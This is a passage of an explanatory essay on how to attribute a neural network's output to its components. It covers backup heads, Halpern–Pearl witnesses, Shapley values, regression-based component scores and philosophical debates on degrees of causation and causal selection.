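On GPT-2's Mary and John task, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the normal model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than chance. Results were weaker outside this task. The method's rankings agreed with a direct measurement of repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires researchers to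 know the primary heads in advance.

In GPT-2, removing all three primary components together had so little effect that a search by simple removal could easily have missed them as well as the backups. Mueller, by contrast, assumes that such a search would find the primary component and miss only the backup.

### Witnesses

McGrath and colleagues end their paper by asking which component is responsible for an output, the layer that had the effect in the normal run or the parts that compensate when it is gone. They suggest looking for an answer in the theory of actual causality, which concerns what caused one particular event. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed its best-known definition, and Halpern revised it in 2015. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, set out the revised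 version, which has three conditions:

1. The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables such that, if we hold them at their actual values and change the candidate cause, the outcome no longer happens.
3. No smaller part of the candidate cause meets the first two conditions.

The variables held fixed in the second condition are called the witness. When Suzy and Billy throw rocks at the bottle, Billy's rock never hits it. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. If we take away Billy's throw instead, the bottle still breaks whatever we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause. The definition therefore agrees with common sense here, unlike the simple counterfactual test.

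In the small network, B is a witness for A because holding B at 1, its output in the normal run, raises A's removal effect from 1 to 3. B would not count as a witness if we held it at any other value.

The definition gives a yes or no, so we have to say exactly which outcome we want to explain. If removal means setting an output to zero, it gives these results:

| Outcome | Causes |
|---|---|
| Mary leads by more than 3 | E; A; B |
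| Mary leads by at least 2 | E; A |
| Mary leads at all | E; A and B together |

We need a witness only in the second row. Removing A alone leaves Mary 3 points ahead, but with B held at 1 her lead falls below 2. B isn't a cause of that outcome, because A's 3 points are enough without it. In the third row, B's single point is enough to keep Mary ahead, so holding B fixed no longer makes A a cause, and we have to remove both to change the outcome.

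The third row also shows how the definition handles overdetermination. In a firing squad of eight, no single member passes the test even with a witness, because holding the other seven at their actual values means that they still fire. The cause is all eight shots together, and each shot is part of it. Witnesses therefore solve preemption, but overdetermination requires changing several components at once.

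Finding every cause by brute force soon becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. Each variable can be part of the candidate cause, part of the witness or free to respond, so n variables give 3ⁿ combinations. Strobel and colleagues, who study a network's inputs rather than its components, rule out whole groups of combinations at once, so they don't have to check most of them individually. They solve problems with up to 28 variables, or about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations, within three minutes each. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small would give about 5.1 × 10⁶⁸ combinations.

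### From removal effect to contribution

Witnesses also explain how the removal effect and the contribution are related. McGrath and colleagues show that if we hold every other component at its normal value, the effect of replacing a component is just the change in what it writes to the output. The score is a sum, so everything we hold fixed cancels:

(component's normal contribution + the rest) − (replacement's contribution + the rest) = component's normal contribution − replacement's contribution

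If the replacement is zero, only the component's own contribution is left. In a real model, we also have to hold the normalisation divisor fixed. A nonzero replacement may add a contribution of its own, although this is usually small when the value comes from an unrelated prompt.

The two measures are therefore the two ends of a range. At one end, every later component is free to respond, and at the other none is. In between, we can hold some and free others:

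| Held at normal output | Loss from removing A | Loss from removing E |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4 |
| A only | n/a | 1 |
| B only | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | n/a | 0 |

The witness that recovers A's 3 points lowers E's effect by a point, because E supports B as well as A. If we hold both A and B fixed, E's effect disappears, because E acts only through them. Someone who held every later component fixed to guard against backups would therefore conclude that E does nothing, even though it is the network's only indispensable component.

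### Averaging over witnesses

Researchers rarely know in advance which components to hold. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, propose averaging over many choices. They draw a set of components to alter and a set of later components to hold at their normal outputs, measure the effect, and repeat:

witness-integrated effect = average over sets M and W of [Y(normal run) − Y(M altered, W held at normal)]

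If we alter one component of the small network at a time and give every witness set an equal chance, A gets (1 + 3)/2 = 2, E gets (4 + 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 2, and B gets 1, because nothing comes after it. A now scores higher than its backup, and E still gets credit. However, we would not measure a loss of 2 in any single experiment on A. That figure is the average of two experiments, and it would change if we drew witness sets differently.

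In GPT-2 small, the method reverses the ranking of the Name Movers and their backups. Without witnesses, the backups have a removal effect of 0.74 and the Name Movers only 0.14. With witnesses, the Name Movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

A backup can outrank its primary when we rank components by removal effect. B comes after A, so it can respond when we remove A, while A can't respond when we remove B. If B wrote 3.5 points without A instead of 3, removing A would lower the output by only 0.5 points, half as much as removing B, even though A had written three times as much as B. A simple ranking by removal effect therefore places a component lower if it has a good backup.

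### Learning which sets matter

Large models have too many possible sets of attention heads to sample properly, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues built a search method called JuntaLearner. It gives each head a number that controls how likely the head is to be drawn. At each step, it adds random noise to these numbers and takes the heads with the highest totals as a set. It alters the whole set on a batch of prompts, with or without witnesses, and measures the effect. It then adjusts the numbers so that sets with larger effects are more likely to be drawn.

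The sets start large and shrink, going from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 for GPT-2 small. A large set is likely to include both a primary head and its backup, so their joint effect shows up early. The smaller sets then help separate the heads that matter from those that were only drawn alongside them. The researchers compare this to finding one odd ball among twelve with three weighings, where each weighing uses fewer balls.

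Measuring every head exactly requires a run for each head on each pair of prompts, so it takes longer on models with more heads. JuntaLearner's running time depends instead on the number of steps, sets and prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact measurement. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact measurement.

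JuntaLearner is only slightly more accurate than exact removal of single heads. In one test, the researchers removed each method's top-ranked heads and measured how much of the behaviour disappeared, giving more weight to results from small sets. Averaged over fifteen combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner scored 0.65 when each model's settings were the same for every task, and exact removal scored 0.64. A version with settings tuned to each task scored 0.67, but the researchers had chosen those settings using the same score.

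These tests give even less support for witnesses. The standard settings for all three models hold no witnesses. Holding every eligible witness made the scores worse in GPT-2 and Llama, and in Qwen3 it improved only a measure of how little the removal harms other tasks. Training on sets of decreasing size, however, helped in all three models. Witnesses may add little once a method already uses sets, because altering a primary and its backup together partly detects the same interaction as holding the backup fixed.

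The tests may also be biased against witnesses. They let all the remaining heads respond normally, so a ranking scores well if it finds heads whose removal damages the model while the backups are free to respond. A ranking that correctly put GPT-2's Name Movers first would do badly, because the backups would compensate for most of the damage from removing the Name Movers.

### The real cause or a different question

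The argument for holding a backup fixed is that the experiment created the backup's response. In the normal run, B wrote 1 point. It writes 2 more only when somebody removes A, so those 2 points can't help explain the score the network reached with A in place. Similarly, Billy's rock didn't break the bottle, and a test that lets it do so in the comparison no longer measures what happened.

On the other hand, the network never produces a run in which E works, A is missing and B writes 1 unless someone overrides two components at once. In the normal run, A also holds B back, so a removal effect of 1 is the correct total for A's two effects. If we keep B fixed, we leave out A's effect on B and measure only the other one.

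Both arguments are right because they concern different questions, which Hall's distinction between production and dependence captures well. The experiment measures what A produced when B is held fixed, and how much the score depends on A when B is free to change. The 3 is therefore no more correct than the 1. In this case we didn't need a witness to find the 3, since we could have read A's contribution directly from the normal run.

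Witnesses are more useful for components like E. Suppose the network had a spare enabler that wrote nothing while E worked and did E's whole job when E was missing. Removing E would not change the output, and E's contribution would be zero as before, so both of the usual measures would miss it. But if we hold the spare at its normal output of nothing and leave A and B free, removing E loses all 4 points. To design that experiment, we have to know that the spare is a substitute for E and that A and B pass on E's effect. The Halpern–Pearl definition avoids choosing what to hold fixed by requiring only that some witness work, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

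When someone disables a component to change what the model does, the backups can still respond. If they disable A to stop the network from choosing Mary, the score falls to 3, which still makes Mary about 20 times as probable as John, so they would also have to remove B. Gong and colleagues found that removing the Name Movers and the backups together in GPT-2 did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

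## Dividing credit among components that interact

Removing A or B alone lowers the small network's score by 1 point, but removing both lowers it by 4. Dividing the 4 points between A and B means deciding how to assign the 2 points that remain after each is credited with the 1 point lost when it alone is removed.

Two components interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is working. To measure the interaction, we compare the score with both of them to the scores with only one:

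interaction of A and B = Y(both) − Y(A only) − Y(B only) + Y(neither)

With E at work, this comes to 4 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −2. A negative interaction means that the components overlap, so together they supply less than the sum of what each would supply alone. E and A interact in the opposite way, because neither produces anything without the other. Their interaction is 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3 if B is missing and 4 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 1 if B is working. An interaction between two components can therefore change with a third, and the last term captures this when we multiply out the network's formula:

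score = 3EA + 3EB − 2EAB

As before, each letter stands for 1 if the component works and 0 if it is missing.

Whether two components interact also depends on how the output is measured. Suppose the only possible outputs are Mary and John, and two components each add 3 to Mary's lead in logits, whatever the other does. Measured in logits, they don't interact. But Mary's probability is 50% with neither component, 95.3% with one and 99.8% with both. The second component adds 45 percentage points on its own and less than 5 when the first is working, so someone who measured probabilities would think the two were largely redundant.

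### Four conditions and six orders

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* explains how to apply it to experiments that disable parts of a system. The parts are the players, and a set of players earns whatever the system scores when those parts are intact and the rest are disabled. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, want the shares to meet these conditions:

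1. The shares add up to the full model's score.
2. A component gets nothing if adding it never changes the score, whatever else is working.
3. Two components get equal shares if adding one always has the same effect as adding the other.
4. If the score is the sum of two other scores, such as the results on two test questions, each component's share is the sum of its shares in those.

Only one way of dividing the score meets all four conditions, and we can derive it for the small network from the formula above. The fourth condition lets us divide each term separately. B makes no difference to 3EA, so it gets nothing from that term. E and A are interchangeable in it, so they get 1.5 each. By the same reasoning, E and B get 1.5 each from 3EB. All three are interchangeable in the last term, so each loses two-thirds of a point.

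E = 1.5 + 1.5 − 0.67 = 2.33

A = 1.5 − 0.67 = 0.83

B = 1.5 − 0.67 = 0.83

We can reach the same numbers by starting with every component missing, switching them on one at a time and recording how much the score rises at each step. A component's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. Three components have six orders:

| Order | Rise from E | Rise from A | Rise from B |
|---|---|---|---|
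| E, A, B | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| E, B, A | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| A, E, B | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B, E | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B, E, A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, E | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

E now gets the largest share, and the shares add up to 4, unlike the removal effects, which added up to 6.

### Why A and B come out equal

A and B get the same share even though A wrote 3 points and B wrote 1. The third condition requires this, because the formula for the score stays the same if A and B trade places. The calculation uses only the scores that the network would reach with different sets of components working, and those scores don't show which component wrote what. The same problem arose with Jane's height, where two different divisions into height particles fitted the same nine measurements.

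Shapley values add up as contributions do, but they measure difference-making, averaged over many backgrounds. Holmes and Watson would each get a Shapley value of one half, even though Watson never fired, because the man dies if either of them is there.

One row of the table matches what the components wrote. When we switch them on in the order the network runs them, E adds 0, A adds 3 and B adds 1. Each component then receives its normal input, because everything before it is working, and nothing after it is there to respond. The same would be true of any transformer if the baseline is zero and we hold the normalisation divisors fixed. A component's contribution is therefore what it adds in the network's running order, and its removal effect is what it adds when it is switched on last. The Shapley value averages over all orders, including ones that don't occur when the model runs normally,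 such as those where A is switched on before E.

Shapley values also depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose that E writes the same signal on every prompt and that A and B both average zero. If we replace missing components with their averages instead of zeros, removing E changes nothing, so its share falls from 2.33 to 0. A and B then get 2 points each.

### Neurons, filters and heads

Biologists needed something like this before interpretability researchers did. Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues note that the vast majority of knockout and perturbation studies disable one element at a time, and suspect that such studies miss how a system works when its elements interact or duplicate one another. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced a way to estimate Shapley values from experiments that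 disable several elements at once. They tested it on a computer model of a neural system and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of a real one.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single removals with Shapley values in a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 had almost no effect, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. This may be because the neuron still sends signals without this connection, and wrong signals can do more harm than none.

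When Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, neuron 0 ranked first. They conclude that removing one element at a time gives biased results. This conclusion partly assumes that the Shapley value is the right standard, since the comparison has no other measure of each neuron's contribution. But they also looked for an explanation in the wiring, and traced the most critical contributions to connections through which two neurons inhibit themselves and each other.

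Nobody can calculate exact Shapley values for a large model, because there are too many subsets of components. The 144 heads in GPT-2 small alone have about 2.2 × 10⁴³. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sampled random orders in which to remove the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier (a filter is a neuron-like unit that looks for the same pattern all over an image). They used two shortcuts, each of which reduced the computation roughly tenfold. Once so few filters remained that the network effectively stopped working, they assumed that removing another would make no difference. They also stopped sampling filters that were already clearly inside or outside the top 100.

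Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. The model therefore depends heavily on a few filters. But random filters are a weak baseline, and the result doesn't show that Shapley values identify important filters better than simply ranking filters by the effect of removing each one.

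*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) takes a more drastic shortcut with attention heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama by ignoring interactions among three or more heads. In the small network, this would drop the −2EAB term and give E 3 points and A and B 1.5 each, for a total of 6. The paper also divides up the variation in which tokens the heads attend to most, rather than the model's performance. It proposes pruning the heads with the lowest values, but a head that always attends to the same place may still be essential, as E is.

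### Predicting the effect of random removals

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, start from a different question. They want to predict what a model will do when any set of its components is missing, a task they call component modelling. Their method gives each component a score and predicts the output by adding up scores:

predicted output = constant + scores of all the components still in place

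To find the scores for one image, Shah and colleagues remove random sets of components, record the output each time and fit the scores by linear regression. For an image classifier with 22,720 components, they used 100,000 random sets, each containing 5% of the components. In tests on three image classifiers, using sets left out of the fitting, the scores predicted the outputs better than four rival methods did, including one that removed each component individually. Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose which components to remove when correcting a model's mistakes or making it forget a whole class of images.

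A sum of scores cannot represent interactions between components. Suppose we remove each component of the small network half the time, at random. The best-fitting scores are then 2.5 for E and 1 each for A and B, with a constant of −1. They predict 3.5 points for the full network, close to the actual 4, but 1.5 for E alone, which actually gets 0. Shah and colleagues accept that there is no obvious reason why a sum should fit a model whose parts interact, and they offer their accurate predictions as evidence that it can. However, their test rarely removes both members of a redundant pair. If a random 5% of the components are removed each time, a component and its only backup are removed together about once in 400 trials, so mistakes about such pairs hardly affect the overall accuracy.

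The scores also depend on how many components the researcher removes at a time. If we remove each component of the small network independently, with the same chance for all three, we get these scores:

| Chance of removal | E | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.78 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.38 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Average over all chances from 0% to 100% | 2.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

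When very few components are removed, the scores are the removal effects. Averaging the scores over every possible removal rate gives the Shapley values, so choosing between these methods partly means choosing how much of the rest of the model to remove while testing a component.

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removes 75% of the heads at once in its main method, because removing them individually barely changed the logits for most samples. Of the removal rates tested, from 12.5% to 87.5%, those above 50% required fewer heads to account for the model's behaviour equally well. Removing many heads helps because a head's substitutes are often missing too. The drawback is that the results show what a head does in a model that has lost most of its other heads.

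### Smoking and asbestos

People can agree on all the data and still disagree about how to divide an outcome among its causes. Luo and colleagues' method for two risk factors makes the source of this disagreement easy to see. Their example uses lung cancer rates from a population study in a Norwegian county. The rate was 0.12% among people who had neither smoked nor been exposed to asbestos, 0.95% among those who only smoked, 0.67% among those exposed only to asbestos, and 4.51% among those with both exposures. When a worker with both exposures gets lung cancer, we want to know how much of it was due to each.

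If we ask what would have happened without each exposure, smoking accounts for 85% of such cases and asbestos for 79%, which adds up to 164%. Luo and colleagues want shares that add up to 100%, so they sort people by what would have happened to them under other conditions. Some would have got cancer only with both exposures. Others would have got it from smoking alone, from asbestos alone, from either one, or without any exposure. Their simplest rule gives all the responsibility to an exposure that acted alone and splits it equally when both were involved. On the assumptions that neither exposure ever prevents cancer and that the groups are otherwise comparable, this gives

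smoking's share = (4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12) / (2 × 4.51) = 51.8%

Asbestos gets 45.6%, and the remaining 2.7% goes to whatever causes cancer in people with neither exposure. Smoking's share, 51.8%, is also its Shapley value divided by the total risk of 4.51 points. The Shapley value is the average of the increase in risk when smoking is added first, 0.83 points, and the increase when it is added second, 3.84 points.

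Between 67% and 79% of these cancers needed both exposures, so the result depends mainly on how the rule divides those cases. We cannot establish from cancer rates that an equal split is right. Luo and colleagues also try a rule that is harsher on negligent employers and gives asbestos 60% of the responsibility when a cancer needed both exposures. Asbestos then gets 56–57% overall and smoking 40–41%. A rule that favours the opposite conclusion gives smoking 61–62%.

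Sometimes the ranking doesn't depend on the rule. In a second, invented set of rates, 4% of people exposed only to asbestos get cancer, and asbestos gets a larger share than smoking under every rule tested. In the small network, E likewise ranks above A by removal effect, Shapley value and regression score, whatever the removal rate. But these all measure difference-making, and E ranks last if we count what each component wrote.

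### Eleven votes to none

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in 2004 that doesn't divide anything. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, quote their main example, in which Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0. Everyone who voted for Mr B is a cause of his victory, but Chockler and Halpern think that each voter is less responsible than if he had won by 6 to 5. Their formula is

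degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things we would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. When the vote is 6 to 5, any of the six could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. When it is 11 to 0, five others would have to switch sides before one person's vote mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6.

For the outcome that Mary leads at all, E has a degree of 1, because the lead disappears without it. A and B each have a degree of 1/2, because either becomes essential once the other is missing. These degrees add up to 2. They measure how close a component is to being indispensable, and they need not add up to 1.

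Something like this measure predicts how people judge members of a team. In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg describe experiments about a cooking contest in which a team wins if at least one member scores highly. When three members scored highly, people rated each of them as less of a cause of the win than a lone high scorer.

Another approach adapts the Penrose–Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power. We list every set of the factors present that would have been enough for the outcome, then count the sets in which each factor is critical, meaning that the set would no longer be enough without it. Three sets are enough for Mary to lead: E and A, E and B, and all three factors. E is critical in all of them, while A and B are critical in one each, so the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. The Shapley value for the same yes-or-no outcome gives 67%, 17% and 17%. Both methods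 rank the factors the same way, but the Shapley value counts orders of the factors instead of sets.

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs think Chockler and Halpern are wrong about the election. They imagine two companies that each dump enough chemicals into a river to kill all the fish of one species, and then add a third company that does the same. They argue that the first company's contribution can't have shrunk, because it did the same thing in both cases. They suspect that our intuitions mislead us because bad behaviour looks more normal, and so more excusable, when many people do it.

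They also borrow the term "pie fallacy" from the philosopher Alex Kaiserman for the belief that every outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to divide. Shapley values assume such a pie, since the shares have to add up to the total. Each company's share falls from a half to a third when the third company arrives. The objection has less force when we divide a logit, because 4 points is a fixed total, but it has its full force when we divide responsibility for a choice, such as the model's choice of Mary over John.

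### Whether causation comes in degrees

Some philosophers doubt that any of these figures measure causation. Sartorio (2020), in *More of a Cause?*, argues that causes only seem to contribute to different degrees, and that we can explain the illusion away. The argument grew out of a debate about war, in which some philosophers think civilians aren't legitimate targets because they contribute little to the fighting. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio illustrates the problem with a dish of black beans and cilantro. The beans make up most of the dish, but any other beans would have done. There is much less cilantro, but nothing else could replace it. The beans are closer to being sufficient for the dish, and the cilantro to being necessary. Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which contributed more overall, and concludes that the question makes no sense.

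E is like the cilantro and A is like the beans, since E had the larger removal effect and A the larger restoration effect.

In a 2025 paper, Sam Baron and four co-authors make a similar objection. According to Illari and colleagues, Baron's group accepts that causes come in degrees in general claims, such as how much smoking raises the risk of cancer, but not in claims about single events. The group argues that there are too many ways to measure such degrees, and that no way of combining these measures gives a single ranking.

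One response is to treat causation as a yes-or-no matter but let contributions to it come in degrees. Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, argues that a wrongdoer should pay for a loss only to the degree that the wrongdoing contributed to causing it. Several things can then each be a cause of the loss, even if their contributions differ. Kaiserman also grants that "more of a cause" has several meanings. In a passage that Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs quote, he lists some of them, including making more of a difference and coming closer to making one. He says that, apart from their uses, "none of these measures is any 'better' than the others".

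Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs accept this and choose a measure specifically for assigning moral responsibility. Suppose it takes ten units of a chemical to kill the fish, and one company dumps nine while another dumps one. Both were necessary, so a measure of necessity gives them equal scores, but most people would blame the first company more. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs conclude that sufficiency is the better guide to blame. Northcott's example of two bolts of lightning has the same structure, but he concluded that the bigger bolt did not produce more of the reaction. The two views may not conflict, since his example does not involve blame. The Shapley value gives each company half, consistent with Northcott's conclusion, because it depends only on whether the fish die and not on how much each company dumped.

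Huzeyfe Demirtas, who defends degrees of causation, distinguishes causing part of an outcome from causing the whole outcome to some degree. In his example, as Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs retell it, Suzy picks 600 apples and Billy picks 400, so Suzy caused 60% of the pile. Many outcomes don't come in parts, but we may still want to say that one person contributed more than another. Logits add up as apples do, and A supplied three of the four. But a model's choice of a word doesn't come in parts, so the claim that A was 75% responsible for the choice needs further argument.

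Illari and colleagues defend degrees of causation for single events but don't look for a unique measure. They argue that scientists usually have too many causes to deal with. A map of the influences on obesity, for example, has 108 factors and about 300 links between them, and a list of everything that contributed to a particular case would help nobody. A person with diabetes who wants to avoid another episode of low blood sugar needs to know whether exercise, insulin or breakfast contributed most to the last one. Researchers can measure how much each changed the episode's probability, timing or severity. These measures can all be useful despite disagreement about which is best, and the patient can decide which of them matters.

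Baron and co-authors suggest that people who call something a weak cause may just be unsure whether it was a cause. Illari and colleagues reply with a study in which participants read about businesses that had dumped waste. When there were more causes of the contamination, people rated each business as less of a cause, but they were no less confident in their answers. Some were completely confident that something was a weak cause. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs worry that researchers typically ask how strongly people agree that one thing caused another, which isn't the same as asking about a degree of causation. Illari and colleagues note that some researchers do ask to what extent one event caused another, and that the patterns are similar across scales and wordings. These results are good evidence that people think of causation in degrees, but they can't show that causation actually comes in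 degrees.

Measurements on neural networks support one of Sartorio's premises, if we treat removal and restoration as rough tests of necessity and sufficiency. The head with the largest restoration effect in GPT-2 small ranked only twelfth by removal effect, so the two criteria can conflict in a real, precisely measurable system. The same measurements also support Illari and colleagues on the value of having several measures, because each ranking comes from a different experiment, and someone who plans to disable a head knows that the removal experiment is the relevant one. Neither these measurements nor further ablations can settle whether either ranking measures degrees of causation, because Sartorio could accept every number and reply that the rankings measure degrees of necessity and sufficiency instead.

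## Choosing which of many causes to name

People usually explain an event by naming one or two causes and leaving out the rest, rather than ranking them all. If somebody strikes a match and a fire starts, we say the match caused the fire, although the fire needed oxygen just as much. Philosophers call this causal selection, and they disagree about whether anything beyond the speaker's interests justifies it. A researcher makes the same kind of choice when naming one attention head out of all the parts a model needed to produce its answer.

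John Stuart Mill thought there was no objective basis for choosing which cause to name. *Causal selection in context* (2025) quotes him as denying any "scientific ground for the distinction between the cause of a phenomenon and its conditions". For Mill, the total cause is everything the effect needed, and we often leave a condition out only because our listeners will take it for granted. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, reports that most philosophers have sided with Mill, but she thinks people's choices are too regular to be whims. When a brick breaks a window, people mention the brick but not the absence of a wall in front of the window, although a wall would have saved it.

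### What actually varied

One attempt to find an objective basis comes from biology, where explanations tend to name genes and leave out the rest of the cell. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, asks what about genes could justify this. He takes an actual population in which the effect varies and looks for the causes that also vary and account for the variation in the effect. He calls these actual difference-makers. A cause that would change the effect if it varied, but doesn't vary in this population, is only a potential difference-maker.

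Waters's main example is the way a cell copies DNA into RNA. An enzyme called RNA polymerase does the copying, and without it there would be no RNA. But the polymerase is the same throughout a typical cell, whereas the DNA sequence differs from one gene to the next. The differences between the cell's RNA molecules therefore come from the DNA, and he concludes that biologists have a good reason to name it.

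On the prompts we used to compare baselines in the small network, A's output switched between 3 and −3, while E's signal was constant. So A is an actual difference-maker for the score on those prompts, like the match, and E is only a potential one, like the oxygen. Yavuz's capital-city neurons are also only potential difference-makers across his questions, because their output was nearly constant.

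As with Jane's height, which cause to name depends on the population. Franklin-Hall gives the example of a red-eyed fruit fly. If we compare it with purple-eyed flies that differ from it in one gene and grew up in the same conditions, the cause to name is the gene. If we instead compare it with genetically identical flies raised at other temperatures, and temperature also affects eye colour, the cause to name is the temperature.

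This seems to let our interests back in, since we choose the population. Waters replies that choosing a population only specifies which effect we want to explain, and that what caused it is then an objective fact. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, agrees about the objective fact but denies that the choice only specifies the effect. Suppose that red eyes also need a certain protein. Having the protein rather than lacking it makes a difference to eye colour, but every fly in the experiment has it, so choosing those flies also excluded the protein from the possible answers.

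Northcott's point applies to sets of prompts. Someone who collects sentences in which the next word is always Mary or John has decided to explain why the model picks one name over the other. These prompts also keep E constant, so E can't pass Waters's test.

### Switches, dials and shades of red

Several causes can vary at once, so the test may leave more than one candidate. James Woodward describes specificity, stability and proportionality as features that make some causes more useful than others in an explanation.

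Specificity is the amount of control that a cause gives over an effect. An ordinary light switch can only turn a light on or off, whereas a dimmer can set many levels of brightness. Waters uses specificity to distinguish DNA from other parts of the cell that also vary, because changing its sequence can produce a great many different RNA molecules.

Lüchinger (2022), in *Searching Probabilistic Difference-Making within Specificity*, sets out a way to measure it:

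specificity = H(effect) − H(effect, given the value at which we set the cause)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among 16 equally likely options has four. Specificity is therefore how much setting the cause reduces our uncertainty about the effect.

We can try this on the small network by leaving B out and supposing that A copies one of 16 equally common names from the prompt when E is on. When E is off, the model favours no name. The effect is which name the model favours, if any.

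| How often E is on | Uncertainty about the effect | Specificity of E | Specificity of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 4 bits | 0 | 4 |
| Half the time | 3 bits | 1 | 2 |
| One prompt in ten | 0.87 bits | 0.47 | 0.40 |

E is a switch, so its specificity is at most 1 bit, and A usually gives more control. But when E is rarely on, what A would copy hardly matters, and E gives slightly more control. Specificity measured this way still depends on the set of prompts.

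Stability is how well a causal relationship holds when background conditions change. For example, smoking causes lung cancer in people with very different diets, so that relationship is fairly stable. In the original network, A and B can each work or be missing, which gives four backgrounds for E. Removing E lowers the score in three of them, all but the one where A and B are both missing. Removing A lowers the score in only two of its four backgrounds, the ones where E works. E therefore has the more stable effect, while A usually has the more specific one. The definitions don't tell us whether stability or specificity matters more.

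Proportionality concerns how much detail to include when describing a cause. In a standard example, a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red and nothing else. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. Woodward thinks it is better to say that the pigeon pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since any other red would have had the same effect. He wants the alternatives to the cause to match the alternatives to the effect, leaving out distinctions that make no difference to the effect.

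Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, argues that the proportionality requirement gives no reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet". "Scarlet" fails the requirement only if the alternative is "not scarlet", which includes crimson. If the alternative is cyan, "scarlet" meets it perfectly, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan.

We would learn very little about what happened from an explanation that had to cover every way of making the pigeon peck. A pigeon may also peck if somebody feeds it, tickles its chin or stimulates its brain with electricity, so the explanation would have to be that the pigeon saw something red, got food, felt a tickle or received a current.

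Franklin-Hall argues that requiring stability does not rule out that list. Each item needs its own background conditions, such as enough light to see the target, so a longer list should be less stable, but we can write those conditions into the list. "A red target in good light, or a tickle under suitable conditions", and so on, is proportional, covers everything and holds in any background, but no scientist would offer it as an explanation. She concludes that Woodward needs some limit on what can count as a cause in the first place.

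One limit she considers, from the philosopher John Campbell, is to prefer causes we can actually manipulate. This may help in psychology, where it is easier to change someone's behaviour by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons. It doesn't help much with a neural network, because researchers can set a layer, a head or a single number with about equal ease.

The scarlet problem also arises for a network. If the baseline is a matched prompt whose correct answer is John, "A wrote 3 rather than −3" and "A favoured Mary rather than John" both meet the proportionality requirement. The second is more useful for predicting other runs, but that advantage doesn't come from proportionality.

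Woodward has since offered another reason to leave out detail. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, fine details may affect an outcome but become irrelevant, or nearly so, once we know some coarser fact. For example, the positions of a gas's molecules can become irrelevant once we know its temperature and pressure. Similarly, if we only want to explain the final logit difference, and no later component reads the head's output, we don't need the individual numbers the head writes, only how far they push the stream in the direction that favours Mary.

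### Removing what the outcome does not need

In Michael Strevens's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, we start with every physical influence on an event and a description of how they led to it. We then delete parts of the description, or make them vaguer, as long as the event still follows from what remains. For example, when a rock breaks a window, the rock's exact path affects the pattern of the cracks but not whether the window breaks, so we leave out the exact path if we want to explain only the breaking.

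The vaguer description must still cover only one kind of process. A sonic boom can also break a window, but Strevens doesn't allow "a rock or a sonic boom" as the explanation, because the two processes are too different physically. This rule would also exclude Franklin-Hall's list of ways to make a pigeon peck.

Some critics think the rule excludes too much. The philosopher Angela Potochnik points to a pair of equations that ecologists use for the numbers of predators and prey. Lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies differ greatly as physical processes, but ecologists explain both with the same equations. Strevens can accept such explanations, though he considers them less deep when they stand alone.

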